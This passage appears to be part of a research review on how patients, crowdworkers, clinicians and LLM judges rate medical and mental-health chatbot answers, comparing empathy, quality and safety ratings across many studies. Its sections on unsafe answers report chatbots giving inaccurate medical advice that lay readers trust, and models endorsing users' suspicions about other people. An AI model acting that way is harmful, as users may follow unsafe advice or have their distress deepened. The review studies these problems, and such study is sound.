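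But LLM judges can be more thorough than people. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Individual raters caught 21% of the passages that medical experts later ruled faulty, and GPT-5 caught 71%. The experts ruled mainly on passages that a person or GPT-5 had already flagged, which favours GPT-5, but new runs of GPT-5 also caught far more than a single person did. GPT-5 still missed errors that people had found, so the two work better together.

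Defenders of crowdworkers can reply that judges of comforting messages should be compared with the people the messages are for, not with experts. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had described their problems also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen the replies made them feel. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts.

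Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be because both groups gave generous marks, and weighted kappa is higher when raters use the same part of the scale. The people seeking support also came from Prolific. The result therefore shows that crowdworkers match other crowdworkers' reactions more closely than communications scholars do. It is weaker evidence about people who are ill. A developer who wants to know how patients will feel could give an LLM judge examples that patients have scored and test it on other patients' ratings.

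The reply is also limited to questions that only readers can settle, such as whether they felt heard. It doesn't apply to whether a dose of warfarin is right, or to endorsement, which lay raters often failed to notice in the study by Chi and colleagues. Thumbs-up buttons in a chatbot collect reactions from its actual users even more cheaply, but users can approve of an answer that harms them.

### What screening can and cannot repair

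Screening can remove careless raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used test questions with well-agreed answers and admitted only people who had approval ratings of at least 95%, English as a first language and some college education. Such filters improve the data, but they exclude many people with low health literacy, so the ratings are weaker evidence of whether a struggling reader would understand an answer.

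Training helps with some tasks. After up to an hour of it, the EPITOME crowdworkers agreed with the experts on warmth at 0.70, better than the experts agreed with one another. On whether a reply explored the person's feelings, they agreed with the experts at 0.51, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.76. Developers can also ask crowdworkers to check claims against sources, which is more realistic work for people without medical training than judging claims from memory. Cecil and Freedman hired certified fact-checkers through Prolific and had them look for published evidence about each suspect passage. The fact-checkers reached the same verdict as medical experts about 73% of the time, although agreement was low after correction for chance (0.18).

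Developers can also select crowdworkers by health history. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), researchers used Prolific's filters to find people with conditions such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, then asked them in a second survey which conditions a medical professional had diagnosed. Prolific verifies people's identities, but this can't confirm a diagnosis. According to *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, platform filters rely mainly on what people report about themselves.

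False claims of a diagnosis matter most when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 crowdworkers have bipolar disorder and all say so, while 3% of the other 980 claim to have it so they can qualify for paid work. Screening by self-report then admits 20 people with the disorder and about 29 without it. Asking about many conditions, without revealing which one qualifies, makes guessing harder. Follow-up questions about treatment can expose some of the remaining false claims, but answering them means disclosing more about one's health.

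Selection by health history brings in lived experience, but raters chosen this way need the same safeguards as any other patients.

Even accurate screening won't bring in the sickest users. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), another study on Prolific, excluded people who had suicidal thoughts or great difficulty coping with severe problems, and its participants had low to mild distress on average. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) recruited through a university mailing list and Reddit and, for ethical reasons, accepted only people with mild to moderate symptoms. These exclusions protect people who might need urgent care. Someone who was suicidal two years ago may remember which phrases helped and which made her close the chat, but she now rates answers while calm and unhurried.

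## Do the groups disagree about quality and warmth?

Adding patients, caregivers or crowdworkers to a panel of clinicians changes what a model learns only if the groups prefer different answers. Several research teams have had two groups judge the same answers, and their results conflict. Most tested GPT-4 or older models.

### Oncologists and people with cancer

The sharpest disagreement between the groups comes from a study in China. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 records of written consultations between people with cancer and 17 oncologists. They gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 and compared its replies with those the oncologists had sent. In 2,364 records the patient wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a scan report, and the other 1,893 involved a decision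 about treatment.

A panel of three oncologists judged the replies. Two worked independently, and the third helped them settle disagreements. Twenty people in treatment for cancer formed a second panel, and each record was rated by two of them. The researchers shuffled the replies and removed disclaimers that would have identified the chatbot. Both panels scored empathy on a five-point scale. The means in the table are calculated from the score distributions, with "poor" counted as 1 and "excellent" as 5.

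| Raters and type of message | Author | Poor | Fair | Good | Great | Excellent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, explanations | Physicians | 15.1% | 30.6% | 47.9% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Oncologists, explanations | GPT-4 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 22.5% | 49.7% | 26.5% | 4.0 |
| Oncologists, decisions | Physicians | 2.9% | 20.7% | 46.3% | 21.4% | 8.8% | 3.1 |
| Oncologists, decisions | GPT-4 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 11.3% | 3.4 |
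| Patients, explanations | Physicians | 2.4% | 13.9% | 22.1% | 34.6% | 27.0% | 3.7 |
| Patients, explanations | GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 35.6% | 40.7% | 16.1% | 3.6 |
| Patients, decisions | Physicians | 0.9% | 2.2% | 26.6% | 43.1% | 27.2% | 3.9 |
| Patients, decisions | GPT-4 | 14.3% | 37.2% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 5.1% | 2.6 |

The oncologists found GPT-4 more empathetic than their colleagues on both types of message. Bai and colleagues write that the patients consistently favoured the physicians, but this is clear only for treatment decisions, where the patients' median was 4 for physicians and 2 for the chatbot. For explanations, the median was 4 for both, and physicians received more "excellent" marks but also more "poor" and "fair" ones.

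On explanations, patients and oncologists rated GPT-4 fairly similarly and disagreed mostly about the physicians, whom patients rated more than a point higher than the oncologists did. On decisions, they also disagreed about GPT-4.

The oncologists and patients differed on quality too. The oncologists judged 97.6% of GPT-4's replies about decisions fully complete. The patients found 35.3% of the same replies incomplete or only slightly complete, compared with 11.9% of the physicians' replies. The patients also found 93.3% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. Part of the gap in completeness comes from the definitions, since the oncologists looked for clinically important omissions and the patients judged whether a reply addressed every question. If the woman with diabetes asked whether she could put off insulin until after her daughter's wedding,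 a medically sound page about insulin might satisfy a physician without answering her question.

Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's extra material, such as words of comfort, lifestyle tips and reminders about check-ups, struck the oncologists as caring, while patients had trouble finding the part that mattered. GPT-4 also often lacked the patient's treatment history, which people writing to their own oncologist tend to leave out because the doctor knows it. When such a patient complained of nausea, the doctor would consider the chemotherapy, while the chatbot might suggest a change of diet. A reply like that can seem cold however kindly it is worded. The researchers may have made matters worse by deleting the chatbot's recommendations to seek professional advice, which could be an important part of a reply about treatment.

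### Bowel disease, portal messages and therapy questions

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease with the book's own answers. Three specialists and three patients chose between the two answers and scored both. They chose ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time. Both groups found its answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality.

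According to the article, the patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic than ChatGPT's, while the specialists saw no difference. The specialists favoured the doctors' answers on accuracy, while the patients slightly favoured ChatGPT's. This disagreement about accuracy is easy to believe, because the patients had less knowledge to check the answers against.

The empathy result is doubtful. The article reports averages across all six raters of 4.06 for ChatGPT and 3.99 for the doctors, yet states that ChatGPT did worse. If the specialists were neutral and the patients favoured the doctors, the combined average should also favour the doctors, so either the averages or the stated direction must be wrong. The specialists were also not fully independent. Their initials match those of three of the article's authors, and they may have known the book, whereas the researchers chose patients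 who had never read it.

Patients had helped write the book's answers to 20 of the questions, mainly about psychological issues, and the book clearly did better than ChatGPT on these. The subject may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that people with a disease can improve an answer as well as judge it.

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, used 59 messages from patients' health records. Six clinicians scored the answers for information quality and empathy, and 30 lay raters from a research registry scored how satisfied they were. The lay raters gave the AI answers 3.96 and the answers written by clinicians 3.05. They were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, while the clinician raters scored its endocrinology answers highest for quality and empathy.

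This is thin evidence for Kim and colleagues' view that satisfaction doesn't follow clinicians' judgment. The lay averages for cardiology and endocrinology were 4.09 and 4.00, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so chance could easily have produced the order. The groups also answered different questions. The lay raters saw only the AI version that clinicians had scored highest, so the study could not have detected disagreement over the weaker versions.

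Users and therapists agreed more in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 150 users through Prolific, about 70% of whom had been in therapy, and 23 licensed therapists. Each participant rated answers to three questions from a public forum. For each question, they saw one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, without being told that a model had written any of them. Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall liking, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. Most of the therapists' results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but all of them favored the models.

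Yet about three-quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general information. People can prefer an answer without wanting help from whoever wrote it, and preference data records only which answer they preferred. The therapists' answers were also forum posts to strangers, and may differ greatly from what they would say to someone they were treating.

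### Where the groups agree

The claim that chatbots sound warmer than doctors became prominent in 2023, when Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), the raters preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of evaluations and found 45.1% of its answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. All the raters were clinicians, so the study could not show whether patients would have agreed.

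Later studies used more kinds of rater. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, and chatbots scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of them. They then pooled the results of 13 studies in a meta-analysis. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

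SMD = (chatbot average − professional average) / standard deviation of the scores

The pooled standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favor of chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time (Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value). Individual studies ranged from −0.99, which clearly favored dermatologists, to 2.08, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

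It also doesn't show that patients and clinicians agree, because most of the studies used only one kind of rater. Six used both clinicians and patients or other lay people, and the review reports each group's verdict separately for four of them. One of those four, on lupus, covered answers in two languages.

| Subject of the questions | More empathetic, according to clinicians | More empathetic, according to patients or other lay raters |
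|---|---|---|
| Mixed specialties, in German | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Thyroid conditions | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Lupus, in Chinese | GPT-4 | No clear difference |
| Lupus, in English | No clear difference | GPT-4 |
| Skin conditions | Physicians | No clear difference |

In three rows one group saw a difference that the other didn't, but the groups never took opposite sides. In the German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients and 15 specialists judged answers to 100 questions from a public website. Both groups rated ChatGPT as more empathetic than the website's physicians, by almost the same margin. The patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 and the physicians 2.70, while the specialists gave them 4.49 and 3.07.

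Richter and colleagues report an even larger pooled effect of 1.02 and note that chatbots did better with both expert and patient raters. This adds little independent support, because three of the four studies they pool are also in the larger meta-analysis, and for the fourth, the bowel disease study, they give the overall quality scores as if they were empathy scores.

Groups can also agree about which AI system is best. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), 20 patients and five rheumatologists ranked how Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search answered 80 questions chosen by patient organisations. The patients ranked Gemini first 59% of the time, and the rheumatologists did so 63% of the time. Both groups most often ranked Google last, partly because the researchers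 counted it as last on the eight questions it did not answer.

Within each group, however, people barely agreed. The single-rater ICC was 0.11 for the rheumatologists and between 0.07 and 0.20 for the patients, depending on what they were rating. The two groups still reached similar verdicts on whole systems, as did the parents and surgeons who ranked answers about hypospadias, so a developer choosing between systems might get the same result from either group. A developer training a model on single comparisons would mostly be recording differences between individuals, whichever group they came from.

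### Longer answers

Chatbots usually write more than doctors do. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. At Stanford, the AI answers were almost six times as long as the clinicians', at 1,471 characters against 254. People comparing the two may be giving the longer answer credit for effort.

Extra length seems to help mainly when an answer is very short. Kim and colleagues found that lay raters were more satisfied with clinicians' answers when these were longer, but the length of the AI answers made no clear difference. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians averaged 2.4, somewhat too short, and language models 3.4, slightly too long. The models also scored higher on empathy,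 at 4.1 against the physicians' 3.2. In a plastic surgery study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher on empathy than the professionals' answers, but its brief ones did not differ significantly from theirs.

A large difference in length can make groups look more alike than they are. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) showed 224 people in Germany a physiotherapist's answer of about 55 words, then a ChatGPT answer to the same question of about 290 words. Nearly 89% tended to rate ChatGPT's answer higher, and having a health-related background made no significant difference. Because the study used one question, a fixed order and answers of such different lengths, people with quite different ideas of a good answer could still have made the same choice.

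Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, removed most of this difference. At an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, 129 patients read two texts about their own visit, one written by the treating doctor and the other by GPT-5 from the same clinical facts. The researchers gave both texts the same headings and aimed for 130 to 150 words in each. Patients scored the doctor's text 4.30 for empathy and GPT-5's 3.97. Their ratings for clarity, usefulness and trust did not differ significantly. Overall, 47 patients preferred the doctor's text, 43 preferred GPT-5's and 39 had no preference.

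So the chatbots' usual advantage with patients can disappear when the texts are of similar length and are about the reader. But the comparison put GPT-5 at some disadvantage. Its instructions asked for a warm tone but forbade a closing remark or anything missing from the doctor's notes, which left little room for the reassurance chatbots usually add. The doctor had also met the patient. No clinicians rated the texts, so we don't know whether they would have judged them the same way.

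Length alone can't explain the conflict in the cancer study, since both panels read the same long replies. The oncologists would have to have taken the length as a sign of thoroughness while the patients found it hard work to read. That is plausible, because an oncologist can skim a familiar paragraph and a worried patient may read every line, but Bai and colleagues did not vary the length to test this.

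### Believing that a physician wrote it

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of an answer's wording from that of its supposed author. They used 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions, along with the original answers. They showed each of 1,454 online participants one answer and said, truthfully or not, that it came from a physician or a chatbot. Participants then rated the answer while imagining they were the patient. The table gives the average empathy scores out of 5.

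| Real author | Participants told "physician" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The physician label raised the score by about 0.3 points, whoever wrote the answer. ChatGPT's wording raised it by about one point under either label. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern. The size of the label effect is somewhat uncertain because the researchers dropped people who misremembered the supposed author or failed other checks, which left 978 people in the "physician" groups and only 476 in the "chatbot" groups.

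Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found smaller effects in the same directions among 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. AI wording raised satisfaction by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and naming AI rather than a human as the author lowered it by 0.13.

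Labels could affect ratings even in studies that hide who wrote each answer, because raters guess. In the study by Wang and colleagues, between 45% and 60% of participants correctly identified both authors for a question, compared with 16% expected by chance. Two of the six raters in the bowel disease study said they could tell the styles apart. The cancer patients may also have recognised the chatbot and marked it down. But on treatment decisions they scored it almost 1.4 points below the physicians, several times the label effect in either experiment. Guessing would explain that gap only if people in treatment for cancer react much more strongly to a suspected chatbot than online participants do.

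### Stakes, language and the meaning of empathy

In the cancer comparison, high stakes can explain why the patients turned against the chatbot, but not why they disagreed with the oncologists. A patient deciding about chemotherapy may want a person who knows them and will answer for the advice. But the stakes seem to have affected both panels by about the same amount. When the task changed from explanations to decisions, the oncologists' average preference for GPT-4 over the physicians fell from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the patients went from near indifference to preferring the physicians by 1.4 points. Both groups therefore moved towards the physicians by 1.2 or 1.3 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 1.6 or 1.7.

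Lay raters don't always dislike AI wording on serious subjects, either. Cavalier and colleagues used invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, and report that raters preferred the AI text however serious the subject was. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of simulated end-of-life care, health professionals and other people both rated physician-revised AI drafts 1.1 points higher for empathy, on a five-point scale, than physicians' own texts. These raters were imagining the situation, while the members of the cancer panel were living with something close to it.

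Whether raters are judging answers to their own health questions may matter more than whether they are patients. In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters judged replies to somebody else. Some raters had the condition being discussed, and others were members of the public. Armbruster and colleagues recruited patients, but each of them rated answers on five specialties, from children's illnesses to surgery, so most of the questions had nothing to do with their own illness.

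Chatbots did less well in several studies where the raters had the condition. People with cancer preferred physicians on decisions, eye patients found their own doctor's text warmer, and people with multiple sclerosis found ChatGPT only slightly more empathetic than neurologists (SMD 0.15). However, thyroid patients, people with lupus who read English answers, and the patients who rated answers about weight-loss surgery all favoured chatbots, so having the disease explains at most part of the difference.

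Culture may also explain the disagreement, since both studies that report patients and clinicians disagreeing in this way come from China. But Chinese thyroid patients and surgeons both favoured GPT-4, and Croatian patients in Split found their doctors' text warmer. Culture is also hard to isolate. In the lupus study, clinicians favoured GPT-4 more clearly in Chinese and patients did so more clearly in English, but the wording of the answers changed along with the language.

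Some of the disagreement may come from the word "empathy." Ruben and colleagues cite research in which lay people tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. When asked a single question about empathy, both groups can use their own definition. An oncologist may be scoring sympathetic phrases while a patient scores whether the writer dealt with her problem. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed in a similar way when one group found a reply dismissive and the other found it validating.

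Only one of the 15 reviewed studies, the one on multiple sclerosis, used a questionnaire validated for measuring empathy in consultations, the ten-item CARE scale. Its SMD of 0.15 was the smallest chatbot advantage among the pooled results. Sympathetic phrases may sway ratings on this scale less than they sway answers to a single question. However, this is a single study that tested GPT-3.5 on four questions.

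Small panels make all of this less certain than the number of ratings suggests. In the cancer study, 20 patients gave about 8,500 pairs of scores, some 426 each. Scores from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than scores from different people. A standard correction is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of ratings, m the number per person, and ρ the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose ρ were only 0.05 for how much people prefer physicians to the chatbot. The 8,500 pairs would then be worth about 380 independent ones. Collecting more records from the same 20 people could never raise that above 400. The volunteers were also 20 of 76 people invited, all of whom had consulted oncologists by message before, and those who liked the experience may have been keener to join. With three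 patients and three specialists, the bowel disease study says even less about patients and specialists in general.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would recruit patients who have just asked their own clinician a question. The clinician and a current model with access to the same medical record would each write a short and a long answer to each question. Another clinician would check all four answers for safety before the patient saw any of them. Half the questions should ask for an explanation and half should involve a decision.

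The person who asked would rate the answers first. Another patient with the same condition, a crowdworker and a clinician from elsewhere would then rate them too. All four would use the same validated questionnaire and choose the answer they would most like to receive. The researchers would calculate the disagreement between patients and clinicians as

disagreement = (model score − clinician score) from patients − (model score − clinician score) from clinicians

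A value near zero would mean that the two groups prefer the same author by the same amount, even if one group gives higher marks overall. If the value were large for long answers and near zero for short ones, the groups would be reacting differently to length. If the patients who asked the questions disagreed with the clinicians but other patients with the same condition did not, personal involvement would be the more likely cause. In that case, a developer couldn't rely on recruited patients to stand in for users.

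To measure the effect of labels, the researchers could hide the author from some raters and truthfully name the author to others. They would need several hundred people in each group, each giving a few ratings, and at least two languages. Raters should score some answers again a week later to show how often people disagree with their own earlier ratings. They should also mark the sentence that most raised or lowered their empathy score. If clinicians marked "I'm sorry you're going through this" and patients marked the line that answered their question, a developer could tell which of the two had led to a higher empathy score.

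## Who recognises an unsafe answer?

If raters overlook a danger, a patient may follow unsafe advice, which is more serious than getting a reply she likes less because they disagreed about warmth. The studies that compared patients' and clinicians' ratings of empathy and quality seldom asked the patients to look for harm, and the hypospadias study didn't ask the parents to either.

### Medical errors that lay readers accept

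Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people without medical training notice inaccurate advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, which helped here because it made many mistakes. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then showed 96 online participants ten answers each, drawn from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 by GPT-3 that the physicians considered accurate and 30 by GPT-3 that they considered less accurate. Participants imagined they had asked the question themselves and didn't know who had answered.

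| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rejected 13% of the less accurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones. They may have sensed a problem in a few cases, but they accepted most of the less accurate answers. Length can't explain this, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

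Some of the mistakes are easy to miss. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a build-up of air under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the condition would probably think GPT-3's answer was honest and cautious.

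However, an answer could be classed as "less accurate" without being wrong, since three marks of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and this seems to have influenced them. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, and they gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. The study therefore shows that lay readers rarely share physicians' doubts about an answer, but it is weaker evidence that lay readers would follow advice that every physician considers dangerous. It also gives developers a reason to hide the source from clinicians who check answers for safety.

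Physicians do recognise clearer dangers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four 2024 chatbots to questions that patients might ask. They marked between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Their instructions included examples of what to look for. One was advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. Another was a reply about a child's fever that left out the warning that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A parent might well follow the broth advice, and would struggle to notice that the fever warning was missing. However, only one physician judged the answers to each question, so other physicians might have found different rates.

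### Endorsement that passes for comfort

In conversations about distress, an answer can be risky even if it contains no medical errors. Chi and colleagues divide emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing. An answer soothes when it treats the user's feelings as understandable, calms the user or affirms their worth. It reframes when it offers another interpretation of events, explains a reaction or gently questions a judgment about someone else. It endorses when it agrees with the user about other people's motives or guilt, or heightens the user's emotion.

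Under the researchers' rubric, "They clearly don't respect you" counts as endorsement, but "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" does not. For the woman with diabetes, "it makes sense that you felt brushed off" would soothe, "he may have been running late" would reframe, and "he has plainly given up on you" would endorse her suspicion. The researchers' concern draws on work about co-rumination, in which friends who repeatedly discuss a problem can intensify the distress even while being thoroughly supportive.

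A short instruction can change how much a model endorses. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend, it soothed and endorsed more than it did without instructions, and reframed less. When they told it to answer as a licensed therapist, it soothed and reframed more, and endorsed less.

To test whether ordinary readers notice endorsement, the study recruited 94 American adults through Prolific. Each read one post and three answers to it: one friend-style, one therapist-style and one that GPT-5.6 wrote without either instruction. The participants filled in a simplified version of the rubric, so they knew what to look for. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme separately coded 60 of the 90 answers. They agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, counting each of its three forms separately within an answer. The majority of lay raters found 18 of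 these 30, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), including 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

Suppose a developer has 200 answers, of which 50 endorse the user's account. At these rates, lay raters would flag 30 of the 50, along with 21 of the other 150. A clinician who checked only the 51 flagged answers would have much less to read, but would never see the other 20 endorsing answers. Developers collecting preference data usually don't tell raters what to look for, and lay raters would probably miss more under those conditions.

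The participants also found the friend-style and therapist-style answers about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings hide the difference between the two styles. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the styles overlapped considerably. In the full set of answers, the friend-style ones presented a guess about motives or outcomes as fact only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist-style ones. If raters took off half a point whenever an answer did this, the averages would differ by less than 0.07, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

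The standard for judging the lay raters was uncertain. The two trained raters agreed well on soothing (weighted kappa 0.80) but much less on endorsement (0.40). The lay raters' average agreed with the trained raters' average about as closely there (0.41), though averaging tends to raise such figures. The 60% figure covers only the places where both trained raters saw endorsement. These were presumably the clearest cases, and the lay majority still missed 12 of them.

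The researchers also did not measure whether endorsement hurt anyone. Endorsement is sometimes right, since the doctor may really have been dismissive, and a patient who gets only neutral phrases may feel that nobody believes her. No outside rater can tell from her message what happened in the consulting room, but a trained rater can recognise that an answer treats a guess as fact, which is a fault even if the guess is true.

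### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues often disagreed about what was unsafe. Such disagreement weakens the case for relying on clinicians, who seem the obvious people to catch what lay raters miss. The researchers wrote messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists practised using the scales together for 90 minutes, then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three.

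| Scale | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor by the usual convention. Averaging psychiatrists' ratings raises most scales to fair, but the scales for boundaries and likelihood of harm stay poor.

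The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from the group mean by an average of 0.60 points for the risk that an answer would support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. A developer would want them to agree more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD. Still, the difference between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

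In interviews, the psychiatrists, labelled A, B and C, expressed different ideas of what an answer is for. A put safety first and asked of every answer, "could this hurt someone?" Answers that avoided harm generally passed even if they offered little else, and A's marks were the highest, averaging 4.19. B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and would fail a safe answer if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. C, who averaged 3.64, wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and stage of development and to be explicit about the limits of AI.

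Suppose a student writes that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot replies with a crisis number and one sentence urging him to call. One judge might accept this reply because it does no harm and points to help. Another might worry that the student would feel dismissed and stop writing. A third might ask whether he could make that call in a home where nobody talks about suicide.

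The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of answers a 2 for lacking a reminder about AI, and gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values, and the interviews support them, but the wording of the scale also made disagreement possible. A 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 was for answers that stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer that recommended a therapist, diagnosed nothing and never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide which part mattered.

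The marks for harm are hard to interpret. According to the article, C saw the most harm, with averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. But in its appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm on the severity scale and no harmful content on the likelihood scale. If the psychiatrists used those scales, C found many answers inadequate but very few dangerous. Marks bunched near the top of a scale also lower the intraclass correlation, much as kappa falls when nearly every answer is safe. The poor agreement figures for harm are therefore weak evidence that the psychiatrists often disagreed about whether an answer would hurt someone.

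Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists might only have learned to conform, or one of them might have given up a defensible clinical position, and that no test exists to prove any of them right. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each outlook is. Nobody rated an answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, as may also be true of the physicians who graded HealthBench.

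### How VERA-MH raised agreement

Clinicians also often disagreed in early work on VERA-MH, Spring Health's test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 15 clinicians rated conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing a user. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had taken appropriate action. Across all five scales, they agreed in 43% of comparisons. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

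A few months later, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reported much closer agreement. Six clinicians rated 90 new conversations, with three rating each one. They judged whether the chatbot detected risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation and kept within the limits of AI. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

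In 336 of the 450 sets of three ratings, all three clinicians chose the same category, which gives three matching pairs per set. In another 113, two of them chose the same category, which gives one. Raw agreement between pairs of clinicians was therefore (336 × 3 + 113) / (450 × 3), or 83%, up from 43% earlier.

The early clinicians had little training and chose between five categories that were hard to tell apart, such as "neutral" and "missed opportunity". In the validation study, clinicians filled in a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis line. The worst item on each scale determined that scale's category: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm. A further category covered conversations with no sign of risk. The clinicians practised beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The feedback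 probably mattered less than the form and the practice, because alpha was already 0.81 after the first 30.

The raters had also changed. All six worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an employer's culture and policies on risk may have inflated their agreement. Because Spring Health changed all of this at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

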